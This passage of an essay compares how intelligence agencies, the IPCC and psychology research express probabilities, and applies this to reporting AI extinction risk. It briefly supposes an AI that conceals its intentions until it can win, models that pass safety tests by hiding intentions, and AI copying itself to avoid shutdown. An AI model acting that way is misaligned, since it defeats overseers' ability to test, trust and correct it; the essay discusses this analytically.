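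Astronomers have a rule for extrapolating from small asteroids to large ones, but nobody has a similar rule for AI disasters. A small disaster could make a large one less likely if it frightened governments into acting. And an AI that hides its intentions until it is strong enough to win might cause no small disasters. In that case, we could learn little about the greatest danger from good forecasts of accidents and fraud.

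Using AI models as forecasters raises further doubts. In July 2026, a model matched superforecasters on the institute's standard test, ForecastBench. Alexander writes that researchers still need to learn how far this success extends to less ordinary questions. About a year earlier, the institute had found that models did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as what will happen *if* a certain party wins an election. Like human forecasters, models have also tended to underestimate AI progress. AIRO's forecasts of how risk changes with AI capabilities depend on both answering conditional questions and predicting AI progress.

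The institute has found one place to check such forecasts directly, the strategy game Freeciv. Researchers can load the same saved game many times, change one thing, and count how often each outcome follows. This gives them a real frequency for events that would happen only once in history, and lets them measure how much worse forecasters do as the questions become more unusual. Forecasting the real world is harder, so success in the game wouldn't prove that a forecaster can judge the risk of extinction, but there would be little reason to trust the extinction estimates of a forecaster who failed in the game.

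## How do intelligence analysts report probability?

Intelligence analysts also have to judge one-off events with little evidence, and governments may use those judgments to decide whether to go to war. American analysts have argued since the 1950s about whether to express their judgments in words or numbers.

### A "serious possibility"

In March 1951, the US intelligence agencies jointly concluded that an invasion of Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's Eastern European allies that year "should be considered a serious possibility". Sherman Kent sat on the board that had agreed on the wording. He recalled in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) that the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked him a few days later what odds the board had in mind. Kent said about 65 to 35 in favor of an attack. This jolted the official, because he and his staff had assumed much lower odds.

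Kent then asked the other board members what they had meant. One had been thinking of odds of about 20 to 80, another of 80 to 20, and the rest were in between. This troubled Kent even more than the official's misunderstanding. The board had already issued 28 other estimates, and its members might only have seemed to agree on those too. People who endorse Christiano's "meaningful risk" of losing control of AI could disagree just as much about the odds without realizing it.

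### Kent's scale and the "poets"

Kent and a colleague, the lawyer Max Foster, decided to give the words fixed meanings. They first attached odds to eleven phrases, but their evidence rarely justified such fine distinctions. On their second attempt they started with the numbers and kept only five levels:

| Term | Probability | Give or take about |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 93% | 6 points |
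| Probable | 75% | 12 points |
| Chances about even | 50% | 10 points |
| Probably not | 30% | 10 points |
| Almost certainly not | 7% | 5 points |

Kent reserved "possible" for important events whose odds nobody could estimate. Writers were to use it without an adjective, as a warning to prepare for the event. "Serious possibility" broke this rule because "serious" implies odds without specifying them.

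Kent also noticed that hedges can compound. On his scale, "we believe" and "likely" each meant about 75%, so a reader who took "we believe it likely" literally would get 0.75 × 0.75, or 56%. Kent thought the reader should ignore "we believe" and read the phrase as 75%.

Some of Kent's colleagues laughed at the scale, and others attacked it. He called these opponents "poets" and his own side "mathematicians". One poet accused him of giving language "a bogus precision". The poets wanted to keep phrases like "may well", which suggest some likelihood when a writer lacks the evidence for "probably". Kent considered that fudging. But he conceded that many readers are poets too, and will miss a word's exact meaning however carefully the writer chooses it.

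Kent gave up on having one fixed vocabulary for every estimate. Wark's survey of 240 intelligence analysts from the same year, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, suggests that he was right about "serious possibility", although analysts agreed more on some other terms. For "probably", 90% of them were within ten points of the most common answer, 75%. For "serious possibility", only 49% were within ten points of the most common answer.

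### The 1976 trial of percentages

The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), which serves the US military, later tried printing numerical probabilities. *If the Weatherman Can* (Marchio, 2014) traces the trial mainly to Robert Ellsworth, the deputy secretary of defense, who kept complaining about vague language. General Samuel Wilson, who took over the DIA during the trial, thought that if weather forecasters could use numbers, intelligence analysts could be more precise too.

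From January 1976, some DIA reports gave a percentage for the probability that a judgment was right and a letter for the analyst's confidence in the sources, from A (high) to C (low). The agency then surveyed 750 readers. Most of the 128 who replied liked the percentages, but few liked the letters. In July the DIA dropped the letters and began putting percentages on all the major judgments in one of its main report series.

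The percentages lasted until at least August 1977, and probably about two years longer in some form. Marchio found no definitive explanation for why they ended, but he thinks one of the most important reasons was that their supporters left. Ellsworth left in January 1977 and Wilson seven months later. The next director had doubted that anyone could usefully quantify uncertainty. Most readers didn't seem to mind that the percentages ended. In an April 1977 study based on interviews with 97 producers and users of intelligence, nobody mentioned the numerical scales as an example to follow.

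Several analysts in the trial had warned that a percentage could make a "hunch" look more precise than it was. Shendruk made almost the same complaint about Hubinger's number fifty years later. Another analyst from that period blamed poor training and the agency's failure to track which judgments came true. That record would have best answered the complaint about hunches, because it would have shown how well calibrated the analysts were. The trial is therefore better evidence of what an organization will keep doing than of whether percentages work.

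### Directive 203 and the UK's Yardstick

Interest in this question revived after US agencies wrongly judged in 2002 that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. The Iraq estimate included confidence levels without explaining them, according to a National Intelligence University paper released by the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2024), which oversees the agencies. In 2004 Congress required the agencies to express uncertainty properly, and in 2007 ODNI issued Intelligence Community Directive 203, its rules for written analysis.

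The current US rules are in ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), a rewrite of earlier rules. Analysts who express a likelihood must use one of two sets of terms, each with seven levels. British analysts use a similar scale, the Probability Yardstick, which appears in the UK Government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025).

| US range | US terms | UK range | UK term |
|---|---|---|---|
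| 1–5% | almost no chance / remote | above 0 to about 5% | remote chance |
| 5–20% | very unlikely / highly improbable | about 10–20% | highly unlikely |
| 20–45% | unlikely / improbable | about 25–35% | unlikely |
| 45–55% | roughly even chance / roughly even odds | about 40% to under 50% | realistic possibility |
| 55–80% | likely / probable | about 55–75% | likely or probable |
| 80–95% | very likely / highly probable | about 80–90% | highly likely |
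| 95–99% | almost certain / nearly certain | about 95% to under 100% | almost certain |

The two scales mostly agree, but an event with a 40% chance is "unlikely" on the US scale and a "realistic possibility" on the UK one. The UK ranges have gaps between them, so a British analyst never has to decide which of two adjacent terms covers 20%. But an analyst who thinks the chance is 22% has to round it, and no term covers exactly 50%. The UK government uses words because most of its judgments don't rest on quantitative data and a figure like 55% would look too precise, which also worried the analysts in the DIA trial.

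Besides choosing the right term, analysts following Directive 203 should explain why they are uncertain, for example because their information is old or incomplete. They should state the assumptions behind a judgment and what follows if those assumptions are wrong. Where appropriate, they should name *indicators*, which are developments that would change the judgment if observed. They should also point out when a judgment differs from an earlier one, and should not avoid a difficult judgment just because they might be wrong.

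ODNI has amended the directive twice since 2015, most recently in June 2023, without changing the scale. One amendment gave more independence to the ombuds, the official who hears analysts' complaints about bias or political pressure. The other required annual training in the standards.

### Likelihood and confidence

Besides stating how likely an event is, US and UK analysts can rate their *analytic confidence*, meaning how good the basis for that judgment is, as high, moderate or low. In the UK, this rating depends on the quality of the information, how rigorously analysts have examined it, and how complex and changeable the subject is. British analysts also explain where the remaining uncertainty comes from and, where appropriate, how they could reduce it.

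Directive 203 bars US analysts from putting a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because readers had been confusing the two. The National Intelligence University paper gives this example of the correct form: "Sylvania probably will invade Freedonia tomorrow. We have moderate confidence in this judgment", followed by the reasons.

The paper calls another version nonsensical, in which Sylvania will "almost certainly" invade and the analysts have low confidence. To see why, suppose that the only evidence of an invasion comes from one informant. If he is reliable, the chance of an invasion is 98%. If he isn't, it is 30%. An analyst who considers him as likely to be reliable as not should give a probability of

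$$0.5 \times 98\% + 0.5 \times 30\% = 64\%$$

which is "likely" on the US scale. Her doubts about the informant have already lowered her probability, so she can't also claim to be almost certain.

The confidence rating is still useful alongside the 64%, because low confidence means that one discovery could easily change the estimate a lot. If the analyst learns tomorrow whether the informant is reliable, her estimate will jump to 98% or fall to 30%. A colleague who got 64% from a long record of similar crises would hardly change his estimate because of one discovery.

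The ratings have worked less well in practice. The paper, which covers events up to April 2019, reports that US agencies defined confidence differently and that "moderate" seemed to have become the default rating. Its suggestions ranged from clearer guidance to replacing the ratings.

### Where did COVID-19 come from?

The agencies used these terms when they disagreed about the origin of COVID-19. In ODNI's *Updated Assessment on COVID-19 Origins* (2021), four agencies and the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates joint estimates, concluded with low confidence that the first person infected had most likely caught the virus from an animal. One agency concluded with moderate confidence that the first infection most likely came from a laboratory incident. Three couldn't settle on either explanation. The agencies disagreed largely because they gave different weight to the same intelligence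 and scientific papers. Ramsey and de Finetti would have allowed this kind of disagreement.

In June 2023 the CIA was still undecided, according to Rappler's *No direct evidence COVID started in Wuhan lab* (2023). CBS News' *CIA now says COVID most likely originated from a lab leak* reports that in January 2025 the agency judged, "with low confidence", that a research-related origin was "more likely than a natural origin". The CIA added that both remained plausible. It had no new intelligence and had reached its conclusion by reanalyzing existing material.

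If those are the only two explanations, "more likely" means that the CIA put the chance of a research-related origin above 50%. The CIA didn't use a term from the scale, so it could have meant 51% or 75%. Even "likely" would have left a 20–45% chance of a natural origin. "Low confidence" means that the evidence was too weak or contradictory to support a firm judgment, so good new evidence could reverse the CIA's conclusion. It doesn't mean that the CIA thought a research-related origin was improbable.

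The Daily Mail's headline was "CIA now says Covid DID come from Chinese lab", which Science Feedback's *Did the CIA conclude that SARS-CoV-2 came from a Chinese lab?* rated misleading. Tom Cotton, who chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, welcomed the CIA's conclusion and said the most important thing now was "to make China pay for unleashing a plague on the world". He was calling for punishment based on a judgment that the CIA itself said might well be wrong. It would be just as mistaken to think "low confidence" meant that the CIA had no opinion, because it had been undecided in 2023 and had since reached a judgment.

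The wording may have made these mistakes more likely. Both the 2021 assessment and the CIA's statement put the confidence level and the likelihood in the same sentence, which Directive 203 forbids in analysts' reports.

The agencies' judgments about COVID's origin also shouldn't be counted as votes. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly released U.S. intelligence memo reveals plans for independent COVID origins study* reports that in January 2025 the CIA, the FBI and the Department of Energy favored a laboratory origin, while four other agencies and the National Intelligence Council favored a natural one. That is a five-to-three split for a natural origin, but the eight judgments weren't independent, because the agencies had much of their evidence in common.

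The 2021 assessment is more useful for explaining what would settle the question. The agencies said they couldn't be more definite without learning either exactly how the virus first passed from an animal to a person, or that a Wuhan laboratory had been handling the virus or a close ancestor of it before the outbreak. They also listed questions that China could answer.

Before writing the assessment, analysts spent two days checking reports against both explanations and found that most fitted both. Evidence that is equally likely under both explanations multiplies the odds by one, so even a hundred such reports shouldn't change anyone's mind. AI researchers have the same difficulty with some safety tests. If a dangerous model would hide its intentions well enough to pass a test as often as a safe one, we can't use a pass to work out which kind of model it is.

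### Does the scale fit AI risk?

On the US scale, a 10% chance that AI kills everyone within a decade is "very unlikely". A newspaper could therefore have reported the figure in Hubinger's post as "Anthropic researcher says AI very unlikely to kill all humans", and the wording would have been correct by intelligence analysts' standards. Hinton's 10–20% would get the same label.

Kent had noted this problem in a footnote. He wrote that a 30% chance of something important being true is highly significant, but that calling it "improbable" would probably sound much more negative than the writer intended. He thought writers could avoid this in many ways, all of which needed a few more words.

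The scale is even less useful for smaller probabilities. Its lowest range starts at 1%, so it has no term for Garfinkel's 0.4% or for the superforecasters' median of 0.38% in the 2022 tournament. On the UK scale, "remote chance" covers one in a million, one in a thousand and one in twenty-five, though few governments would respond to all three the same way.

Disaster planners use finer scales. Staffordshire Resilience Forum's *SRF Community Risk Matrix* (2026), which covers an English county, divides likelihood into five levels. The lowest is below 0.2% and the next is 0.2–1%. The matrix plots likelihood against impact, so readers can see when an improbable event would be very damaging. This deals with Kent's problem better than a longer list of words would. The UK's national security risk assessment goes lower and generally considers risks with at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening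 in the next year, according to a document released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024). Staffordshire's lowest level doesn't separate one in a thousand from one in a million, so for extinction, a researcher needs to give the number itself or use levels that each cover a factor of ten.

Someone who thinks nobody can estimate the risk could follow Kent and call extinction by AI "possible". That would be more honest than inventing a percentage, but it would give a government little help in deciding how much to spend on prevention. Kent was still willing to give odds of 65 to 35 about Yugoslavia, even though he recognized that Moscow might not have decided what to do. Whether to give odds depends on whether the evidence favors some odds over others, and people who give a p(doom) disagree about that.

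Intelligence agencies also check their analysts' work. Analysts have to describe their sources and how much they trust those sources. For the COVID-19 assessment, they held a debate in which teams argued for each explanation, then put the draft through four rounds of outside review. Hubinger may have discussed his estimate with colleagues, but his post gave readers no sources to examine and no sign that anyone had reviewed the number.

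Such checks don't guarantee a good answer, as the Iraq estimate showed. Organizations can also discourage disagreement. The Statesman's *Tulsi Gabbard releases declassified COVID-19 files alleging Fauci shaped virus-origin assessments* reports complaints of career setbacks and of pressure against dissenting views. A researcher working alone is freer to dissent and can still use much of the method, such as stating assumptions, asking a colleague to argue the other side, and naming developments that would raise or lower the estimate.

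The rule about separate sentences is harder to copy. It works for officials who receive the whole report, but journalists and people on social media often quote one sentence. When Kent's office had to produce tables about weapons that another country hadn't yet built, it printed a warning across them in red, telling readers not to use them without the full explanation. A researcher posting on X can't do that, but can put the warning in the same sentence as the number, as in "My guess, which isn't based on any model, is 10%." This breaks the spirit of the American rule, but anyone who quotes the whole sentence will also quote the warning.

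## How does the UN climate panel report uncertainty?

The UN's climate panel first judges how good the evidence is, and normally gives a probability only if the evidence is good enough. This is stricter than the practice of American intelligence analysts, who may give a probability even when they have low confidence in it.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) has assessed climate research for the world's governments since 1988. Volunteer scientists write its reports, and 195 governments approve the summaries line by line. The three groups of authors, who cover physical science, impacts and ways to cut emissions, used to describe uncertainty differently. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) gave them a common set of rules.

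### Evidence, agreement and confidence

Authors first rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency. Evidence is usually most robust when several independent lines of good research agree, so ten papers that rely on one data set are weaker evidence than ten that use separate data sets.

Next, they rate agreement among scientists in the field, not just among the people writing the chapter. The rating is low, medium or high, and a well-established explanation gets a higher rating than one with serious competitors.

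If the two ratings are good enough, the authors combine them into a level of *confidence*: very low, low, medium, high or very high. There is no formula for this, so two teams could reasonably turn "medium evidence, high agreement" into different levels, although better evidence and wider agreement should generally bring higher confidence.

Confidence in this sense isn't a probability, so "medium confidence" doesn't mean 50%. The IPCC's previous rules did attach numbers to the levels, with "high confidence" meaning about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct. The InterAcademy Council, an organization of national science academies, reviewed the IPCC in 2010 and advised it to stop using the confidence scale "to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes", according to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*. Many people's p(doom) estimates also assign a subjective probability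 to an ill-defined outcome.

### The likelihood scale

The second measure, *likelihood*, is a probability expressed in words. The scale has seven main terms and three optional ones, in italics below.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| *Extremely likely* | 95–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| *More likely than not* | above 50%, up to 100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
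| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| *Extremely unlikely* | 0–5% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The panel's ranges overlap, unlike those in US Directive 203. An event with a 0.5% chance is unlikely, very unlikely, extremely unlikely and exceptionally unlikely. Authors should choose the most informative wording, but a reader who sees "unlikely" can't rule out a 0.5% chance.

The overlap is useful when authors can defend only one end of a range. A team may have good reason to think that a probability is at least 66% without knowing whether it is 70% or 99%, and can then use "likely". Hubinger's ">10%" also gives only a lower bound, but no term on the scale matches it. His estimate is compatible with every term except "very unlikely" and those below it.

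Mastrandrea and colleagues prefer numbers, such as "90–95%", when authors have enough information. They also warn against using "about as likely as not" to express ignorance. De Finetti saw the same mistake in treating an unknown temperature as zero degrees.

### When authors may give a likelihood

What authors should report depends on how much they know:

| What the authors know | What they should report |
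|---|---|
| The processes are poorly understood or can't be measured | Evidence and agreement only, with the governing factors and key indicators |
| The direction of a change but not its size | Confidence, if possible |
| Its order of magnitude | Confidence, if possible, and confidence in any assumption that strongly affects the result |
| A range | A likelihood for the range if possible, otherwise confidence |
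| The probability of an event | A likelihood, for which confidence should be high or very high |
| A full probability distribution | The distribution or its percentiles, for which confidence should be high or very high |

Authors who can't assign confidence in the second or third case also use the ratings for evidence and agreement instead. The rules allow subjective probabilities, since a probability can come from expert judgment as well as from statistics or models, but these should be based on good evidence.

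For example, the IPCC has assessed a possible disaster in the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation, a system of ocean currents that carries heat north. Its report called an abrupt transition or collapse this century "very unlikely", with high confidence, for the scenarios considered. "Very unlikely" means that the chance is at most about 10%, and "high confidence" means that good evidence supports that limit.

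Authors sometimes give a likelihood with only medium confidence. The note does not rule this out, since it lets them omit the confidence level only when that level is high or very high.

### Advice on judgment

Groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it. Mastrandrea and colleagues therefore suggest that each author write down an estimate before the discussion starts. Suppose five authors privately put a risk at 1%, 3%, 10%, 25% and 40%. If a senior colleague speaks first and says 10%, the others may all end up between 5% and 15%, and without the written estimates nobody will learn how much they disagreed.

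Experts also tend to underestimate *structural uncertainty*, the chance that their basic understanding of how something works is incomplete or wrong. A climate model may give a narrow range of results because it leaves out an important process, and Carlsmith's six-step estimate has the same weakness.

Every important finding needs a *traceable account*, a passage in the chapter that describes the evidence, the disagreements and the assumptions behind the rating. Authors should consider stating both sides of a probability, because a 10% chance of dying sounds worse than a 90% chance of surviving. When one finding depends on another, they should rate the cause and the effect separately, because we may know a lot about what would follow from an event but little about whether it will happen.

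Mastrandrea and colleagues also encourage authors to report improbable outcomes with severe effects, with numbers if possible and in words if not. A town planning a levee, for example, needs to know how high the sea could rise as well as the middle of the projected range. The IPCC had recently had trouble reporting such outcomes. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a critical study of the panel, recounts that the IPCC left rapid ice-sheet flow out of the assessment in its fourth report, although it disclosed the omission.

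### How authors have used the rules

Many IPCC authors don't read the terms as the note defines them. In 2018, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues surveyed IPCC authors from several disciplines for *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (2022). They asked which range of probabilities best fitted each of four combinations of terms, and counted an answer as correct if the whole range lay within the official one.

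| Wording | Answers within the official range |
|---|---|
| Likely, high confidence | 50% |
| Likely, medium confidence | 18% |
| Very unlikely, high confidence | 42% |
| Very unlikely, medium confidence | 20% |

This is a strict test, since someone who answered "60–80%" for "likely" would fail it. But the ranges for "very unlikely" averaged 16 percentage points wide, while the official range is 10. Some respondents may also have been new to the IPCC.

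Of the 16 physical scientists who answered, 87% said they were familiar or very familiar with the note, compared with 64% of social scientists and engineers. With so few physical scientists, the difference could easily be due to chance. One respondent complained of "being shoehorned into current confidence language guidelines" when writing about human choices and values.

The authors' ranges were closer to 50% when a finding had "medium confidence", even though the official meaning of "likely" doesn't change with confidence. This may reflect disagreement about how the two scales relate. Kause and colleagues note that, in earlier interviews, some IPCC authors treated the scales as interchangeable, while others saw confidence as a separate judgment about the quality of the model that produced a likelihood. Most of the 14 people interviewed took the second view.

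The two readings can produce different reports from the same evidence. Suppose a model gives a 95% chance that a glacier will lose half its ice by 2100. An author thinks there is a 70% chance that the model is sound, and that if it isn't, the chance of losing that much ice is 50%. Her overall probability is

$$0.7 \times 95\% + 0.3 \times 50\% = 81.5\%$$

On the first reading, she should write "likely", because her doubts about the model have already lowered the probability. On the second, she should write "very likely (medium confidence)", because 95% is the model's result and her doubts belong in the confidence rating. A minister who reads the second version may think the chance is at least 90%, although the author herself thinks it is lower.

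Likelihoods are rare in some IPCC reports. In the summary of the 2019 report on the oceans and ice, over 98% of the calibrated terms were levels of confidence. Findings with low certainty are common in the chapters but nearly disappear from the summaries, partly because space is short and governments ask why they should read about something the authors aren't sure of. The summaries could therefore easily omit a severe but poorly understood danger.

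Governments also bargain over the terms. At the 2021 approval meeting, Saudi Arabia objected to the word "unequivocally" in a sentence about human influence on the climate, and later argued that "dominant" wasn't part of the IPCC's calibrated language. Germany pushed for stronger wording, asking why the panel called one finding "virtually certain" instead of stating it as a fact. *Uncertainty* describes some of these interventions as a way to slow the proceedings and raise doubts. A panel on AI would probably face the same tactics from governments with large AI industries.

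### What the seventh cycle has changed

The IPCC used the 2010 note for its fifth and sixth reports and seems to be using it for the seventh, which it began in 2023. IPCC's *Background material* (2026), a briefing for a February workshop on assessment methods, still cites the note as the basis for confidence ratings. The briefing, which the panel hasn't endorsed, suggests adding more detailed guidance for particular kinds of evidence. Such workshops don't change the rules by themselves. IPCC (2026) stressed in its report on another workshop, held at the same time, that the results were recommendations, not decisions.

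Michael Mastrandrea, the first-named author of the 2010 note, co-wrote *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation* (2026) with Miersch, Lamb and colleagues. The paper argues that confidence ratings often rest on expert judgment instead of a process that others could repeat. It recommends that authors who assess the effects of past climate policies use systematic reviews, which search for and grade all the relevant studies by a fixed method. For the seventh report, IPCC (2026) scheduled expert review of the first draft of the physical-science volume for August 10 to October 2.

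The workshop briefing also warned that AI can't assign confidence or likelihood ratings, citing research in which general-purpose language models tended to be overconfident. A model has since matched superforecasters on ForecastBench, so that claim may already be out of date, although judging the quality of a whole scientific literature is a different skill from forecasting an event.

### Rating loss of control by 2035

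An author team applying the 2010 rules to AI would first need a well-defined outcome, such as "By the end of 2035, AI systems are acting against people's wishes on a large scale, and nobody can stop or correct them."

The evidence for and against this includes theoretical arguments, experiments on existing models and expert forecasts. A cautious team would still call the evidence limited, because there is no past case, the experiments cover only present models, and the forecasts depend on one another and on the wording of the question.

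Agreement is low. In the 2022 tournament, the experts' median probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050 was about seven times the superforecasters'. The two clusters of experts in Field's survey disagreed even about whether people can control AI.

With limited evidence and low agreement, the team should report only those two ratings, along with the main factors and indicators. Its finding might read:

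> AI systems could escape human control by 2035 (limited evidence, low agreement). The risk depends largely on how fast AI improves and whether developers learn to align it. Concern would increase if independent testers found that an AI can copy itself and avoid being shut down.

Another team might give the experiments more weight and rate the evidence as medium. It could then assign low confidence to the claim that AI *will* escape control by 2035. Under the note, authors should present low-confidence findings only for areas of major concern, and should carefully explain why they are presenting them. This subject would surely qualify. As with the CIA's judgment on COVID-19, low confidence wouldn't mean the event was improbable. Neither team should give a likelihood, because that normally requires high confidence.

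This rule also applies to survey results. The team could report with high confidence that the median expert on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave a 5% chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 if progress is rapid. That finding would describe what experts believe, but the team would still have little confidence that 5% is the right probability.

The team could split the question, as the note advises for conditional findings. It might report medium confidence that AI will surpass people at most mental work by 2035, but low confidence that people would then lose control of it. Readers would learn which part of the argument needs better evidence.

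### The number that decision makers supply

One objection to withholding a probability is that governments have to act anyway. One minister may read "limited evidence, low agreement" as close to zero and another as 50%. Each would then be relying on a worse number than the experts' rough estimate, probably without telling anybody. Mastrandrea and colleagues accept that good decisions depend on information about possible consequences and their probabilities, so by their own account, leaving out the number makes good decisions harder.

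Publishing a number has a drawback too, because governments might treat an official panel's 5% as settled when the next panel could just as easily say 0.5%.

Often, though, a government needs to know only whether the risk is above some threshold. Suppose that a safety measure costs $10 billion and would halve the probability *p* of a catastrophe that would do $100 trillion of damage. Counting only money, the measure is worth buying if

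$$0.5 \times p \times \$100\text{ trillion} > \$10\text{ billion}, \qquad \text{that is, if} \qquad p > 0.02\%$$

Experts who disagree about whether the risk is 1% or 10% can still agree that it is above 0.02%. If the measure cost $1 trillion, the threshold would rise to 2%, and their disagreement would matter again. The International AI Safety Report and the UN's scientific panel on AI, which both assess AI research for governments, could report whether a risk is above thresholds like these even when the evidence can't support a single percentage.

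## Do readers understand words or numbers better?

An expert panel can report a probability as a word, a number or both. The IPCC mostly uses words, which it defines in a separate table. Psychologists have used its reports to test whether readers interpret the words as defined.

### How people read the climate panel's words

Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty*, gave 223 volunteers sentences from the IPCC's 2007 report that contained terms such as "likely" and "very unlikely". For each term, the volunteers gave the probability they thought the authors meant, along with the lowest and highest values it could cover. One group got no help, a second could consult the IPCC's table, and a third saw the numbers next to the term in each sentence.

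Many answers differed from the official meanings, even among people who had the table. People who saw the numbers in the sentence came closest. Most errors were toward 50%, so readers took "very likely" to mean a lower probability than the official meaning, and "very unlikely" to mean a higher one.

Budescu's team later repeated the comparison with 25 samples in 24 countries, using 17 languages. Readers again took the words to mean probabilities closer to 50% than intended, and printing the numerical range beside the word reduced this error. In an American survey by the same team, people's politics and their opinions about climate change also affected how they read the words, but adding the numbers helped whatever their views.

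The pull toward the middle may come partly from random misreading rather than bias in the usual sense. Someone who misreads a term that means 1% can guess at most one point too low but up to 99 points too high, so random errors raise the average. Bodenberger and Thommes (2025), in *Words or Numbers?*, asked 149 British adults to translate "exceptionally unlikely", which the IPCC uses for probabilities of at most 1%. The average answer was 10%, and one person said 95%. But the median was 5%, so a few very high guesses can't explain the whole error. If a panel used the term as the IPCC does and called extinction by AI "exceptionally unlikely", a typical reader would think the probability was at least five times higher than the panel meant.

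### Words, numbers or both together

*Facilitating sender-receiver agreement in communicated probabilities* (Mandel and Irwin, 2021) tested whether people need the words at all. Its 1,202 participants read an intelligence analyst's forecast of the chance that half of a group of 1,000 displaced civilians would survive (or, for some participants, die). The analyst gave this chance as a word ("likely" or "unlikely"), as NATO's range for that word (60–90% or 10–40%), or as both. Participants then estimated the probability that the analyst had in mind.

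| What people read | Best estimate inside NATO's range | Answered about 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Word only | 40% | 37% |
| Word and range | 69% | 9% |
| Range only | 69% | 6% |

Among people who saw only a word, the median answers for "likely" and "unlikely" were nearly the same, at about 50%. Everyone included in the table had seen NATO's definitions shortly before. Those who chose to look at the definitions again did better, but still worse than people who were shown the numbers.

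Some of the people who answered 50% may have meant "I don't know". They were no worse at arithmetic than the others. About one in ten of the word-only group gave 50% as their answer and as both the lowest and highest possible values. Mandel and Irwin suspect that these people can't easily connect a word like "likely" with any number. The forecast's mention of "half" the civilians might also have prompted people to answer 50%, though it appeared in all three formats.

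The two groups shown numbers had an easier task, because the right answer stayed on the screen and they only had to copy it. This limits what the experiment can show about understanding, though the practical argument for numbers is also that readers don't have to translate them. Surprisingly, 31% of the people in these two groups still answered outside the range. Many participants were probably not paying much attention, since roughly a fifth of all participants gave a best estimate below their own lowest value or above their own highest.

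Adding the word to the range made no difference here, and sometimes a word misleads readers. Mandel and Irwin cite a study of information for cancer patients in which readers overestimated the risk of side effects much more when they saw "common" with "up to 1 in 10" than when they saw "up to 1 in 10" alone. Schneider, Kerr and colleagues (2023), in *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis*, still advise using words and numbers together. Their main point is that a word should never appear without a number, and both sets of experiments support that.

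### The same word for different events

Readers can also give the same word very different values in different settings. Bodenberger and Thommes' participants put "unlikely" at 27% on average. *Cultivating credibility with probability words and numbers* (Collins and Mandel, 2019) describes an experiment about a stock that was "unlikely" to rise, in which the average was 48%. One likely reason for the difference is that the first group saw five terms, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and could compare them, while the second group saw only one, as newspaper readers usually do.

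How people interpret a probability word also depends on the event it describes. In 1986, Thomas Wallsten and colleagues showed that people give the same word a higher probability when it describes something they think of as common. For example, they might read a "slight chance" of snow as a higher number in December than in October. In 2011, the psychologists Adam Harris and Adam Corner found that people also read the same word as a higher probability when the outcome was worse.

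Human extinction has never happened and is about as severe as an outcome can be, so these two effects should push readers in opposite directions. We can't tell which effect is stronger without testing. "Unlikely" might therefore suggest a different probability in a sentence about AI-enabled fraud than in one about extinction, even if the researcher meant 25% both times.

### When a word sounds like advice

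The wording of a probability can also imply what people should do. "There is some chance I'll come" and "It's doubtful I'll come" can describe the same probability, but only the first suggests setting another place at the table. Psychologists call this *directionality*. Low numbers usually draw attention to the possibility that the event will happen, whereas "unlikely" draws attention to the possibility that it won't.

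Collins and Mandel tested how this affects a forecaster's reputation, in experiments with 258 and 601 people. Participants imagined that a financial adviser had forecast how likely a stock's price was to rise by a large amount, using either a word ("unlikely" or "likely") or a number (about 20% or 70% in the first experiment, and 25% or 75% in the second). They then learned that they had followed the forecast, whether the price rose, and whether they ended up richer or poorer.

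When the adviser had given a low probability and the price rose anyway, people found the adviser more credible if the forecast had been a number. When the price didn't rise, they preferred the adviser who had said "unlikely". The format made no difference for high probabilities. People seemed to be judging whether the implied advice had turned out well. Once Collins and Mandel accounted for that, the forecast's accuracy was almost unrelated to the adviser's credibility.

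This gives AI researchers who care about their reputation a reason to prefer words to numbers. If humanity survives, a researcher who called extinction "unlikely" will probably look wiser than one who put it at 20%, even if both meant the same thing.

In the second experiment, participants also rated how clear the forecast was before they learned the outcome. When the probability was low, they rated "unlikely" as clearer about what to do than about how probable the rise was, and the number as clearer about the probability than about what to do. Collins and Mandel recommend that experts give forecasts in numbers and then argue for their advice separately. A researcher who thinks that a 10% risk justifies a pause in AI development can give the estimate and then argue for the pause, and a reader can accept one and reject the other.

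### Putting money on a word

All of these experiments asked for opinions, but Bodenberger and Thommes also observed how people acted on a probability. Their 200 participants each drew five lottery tickets that paid either £2 or nothing, and named the lowest price at which they would sell each one. A computer then made a random offer and bought the ticket if the offer was higher than that price. Participants couldn't influence the offer, so they did best by naming what the ticket was worth to them. One of each participant's tickets counted for real money.

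Of the 200, 51 saw the chance of winning as a number and 149 saw it as an IPCC term.

| Chance of winning | Average payout | Price asked, number | Price asked, word |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, "exceptionally unlikely" | 2p | 75p | 76p |
| 25%, "unlikely" | 50p | 98p | 89p |
| 50%, "about as likely as not" | 100p | 120p | 109p |
| 75%, "likely" | 150p | 154p | 140p |
| 99%, "virtually certain" | 198p | 173p | 163p |

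For the three highest chances, people valued the tickets less when they read words instead of numbers. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to be the cause, because the gap was still 14p at 50% and 23p at 75% when Bodenberger and Thommes compared only people who had translated the words roughly as intended. The researchers think people dislike not knowing exactly what a word means, even if they guess right. The evidence is fairly weak, because the number group was small and differences as large as those in the table would arise by chance about 8 or 9% of the time.

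The first row is more relevant to extinction risk. People wanted about 75p to sell a ticket worth 2p on average, whether they read "1%" or "exceptionally unlikely". Participants who did well on a short numeracy test wanted much less. So readers can learn from a number how small a risk is and still not treat it as small, and the public may react to "1%" much as it would to "10%".

### "5%" or "1 in 20"

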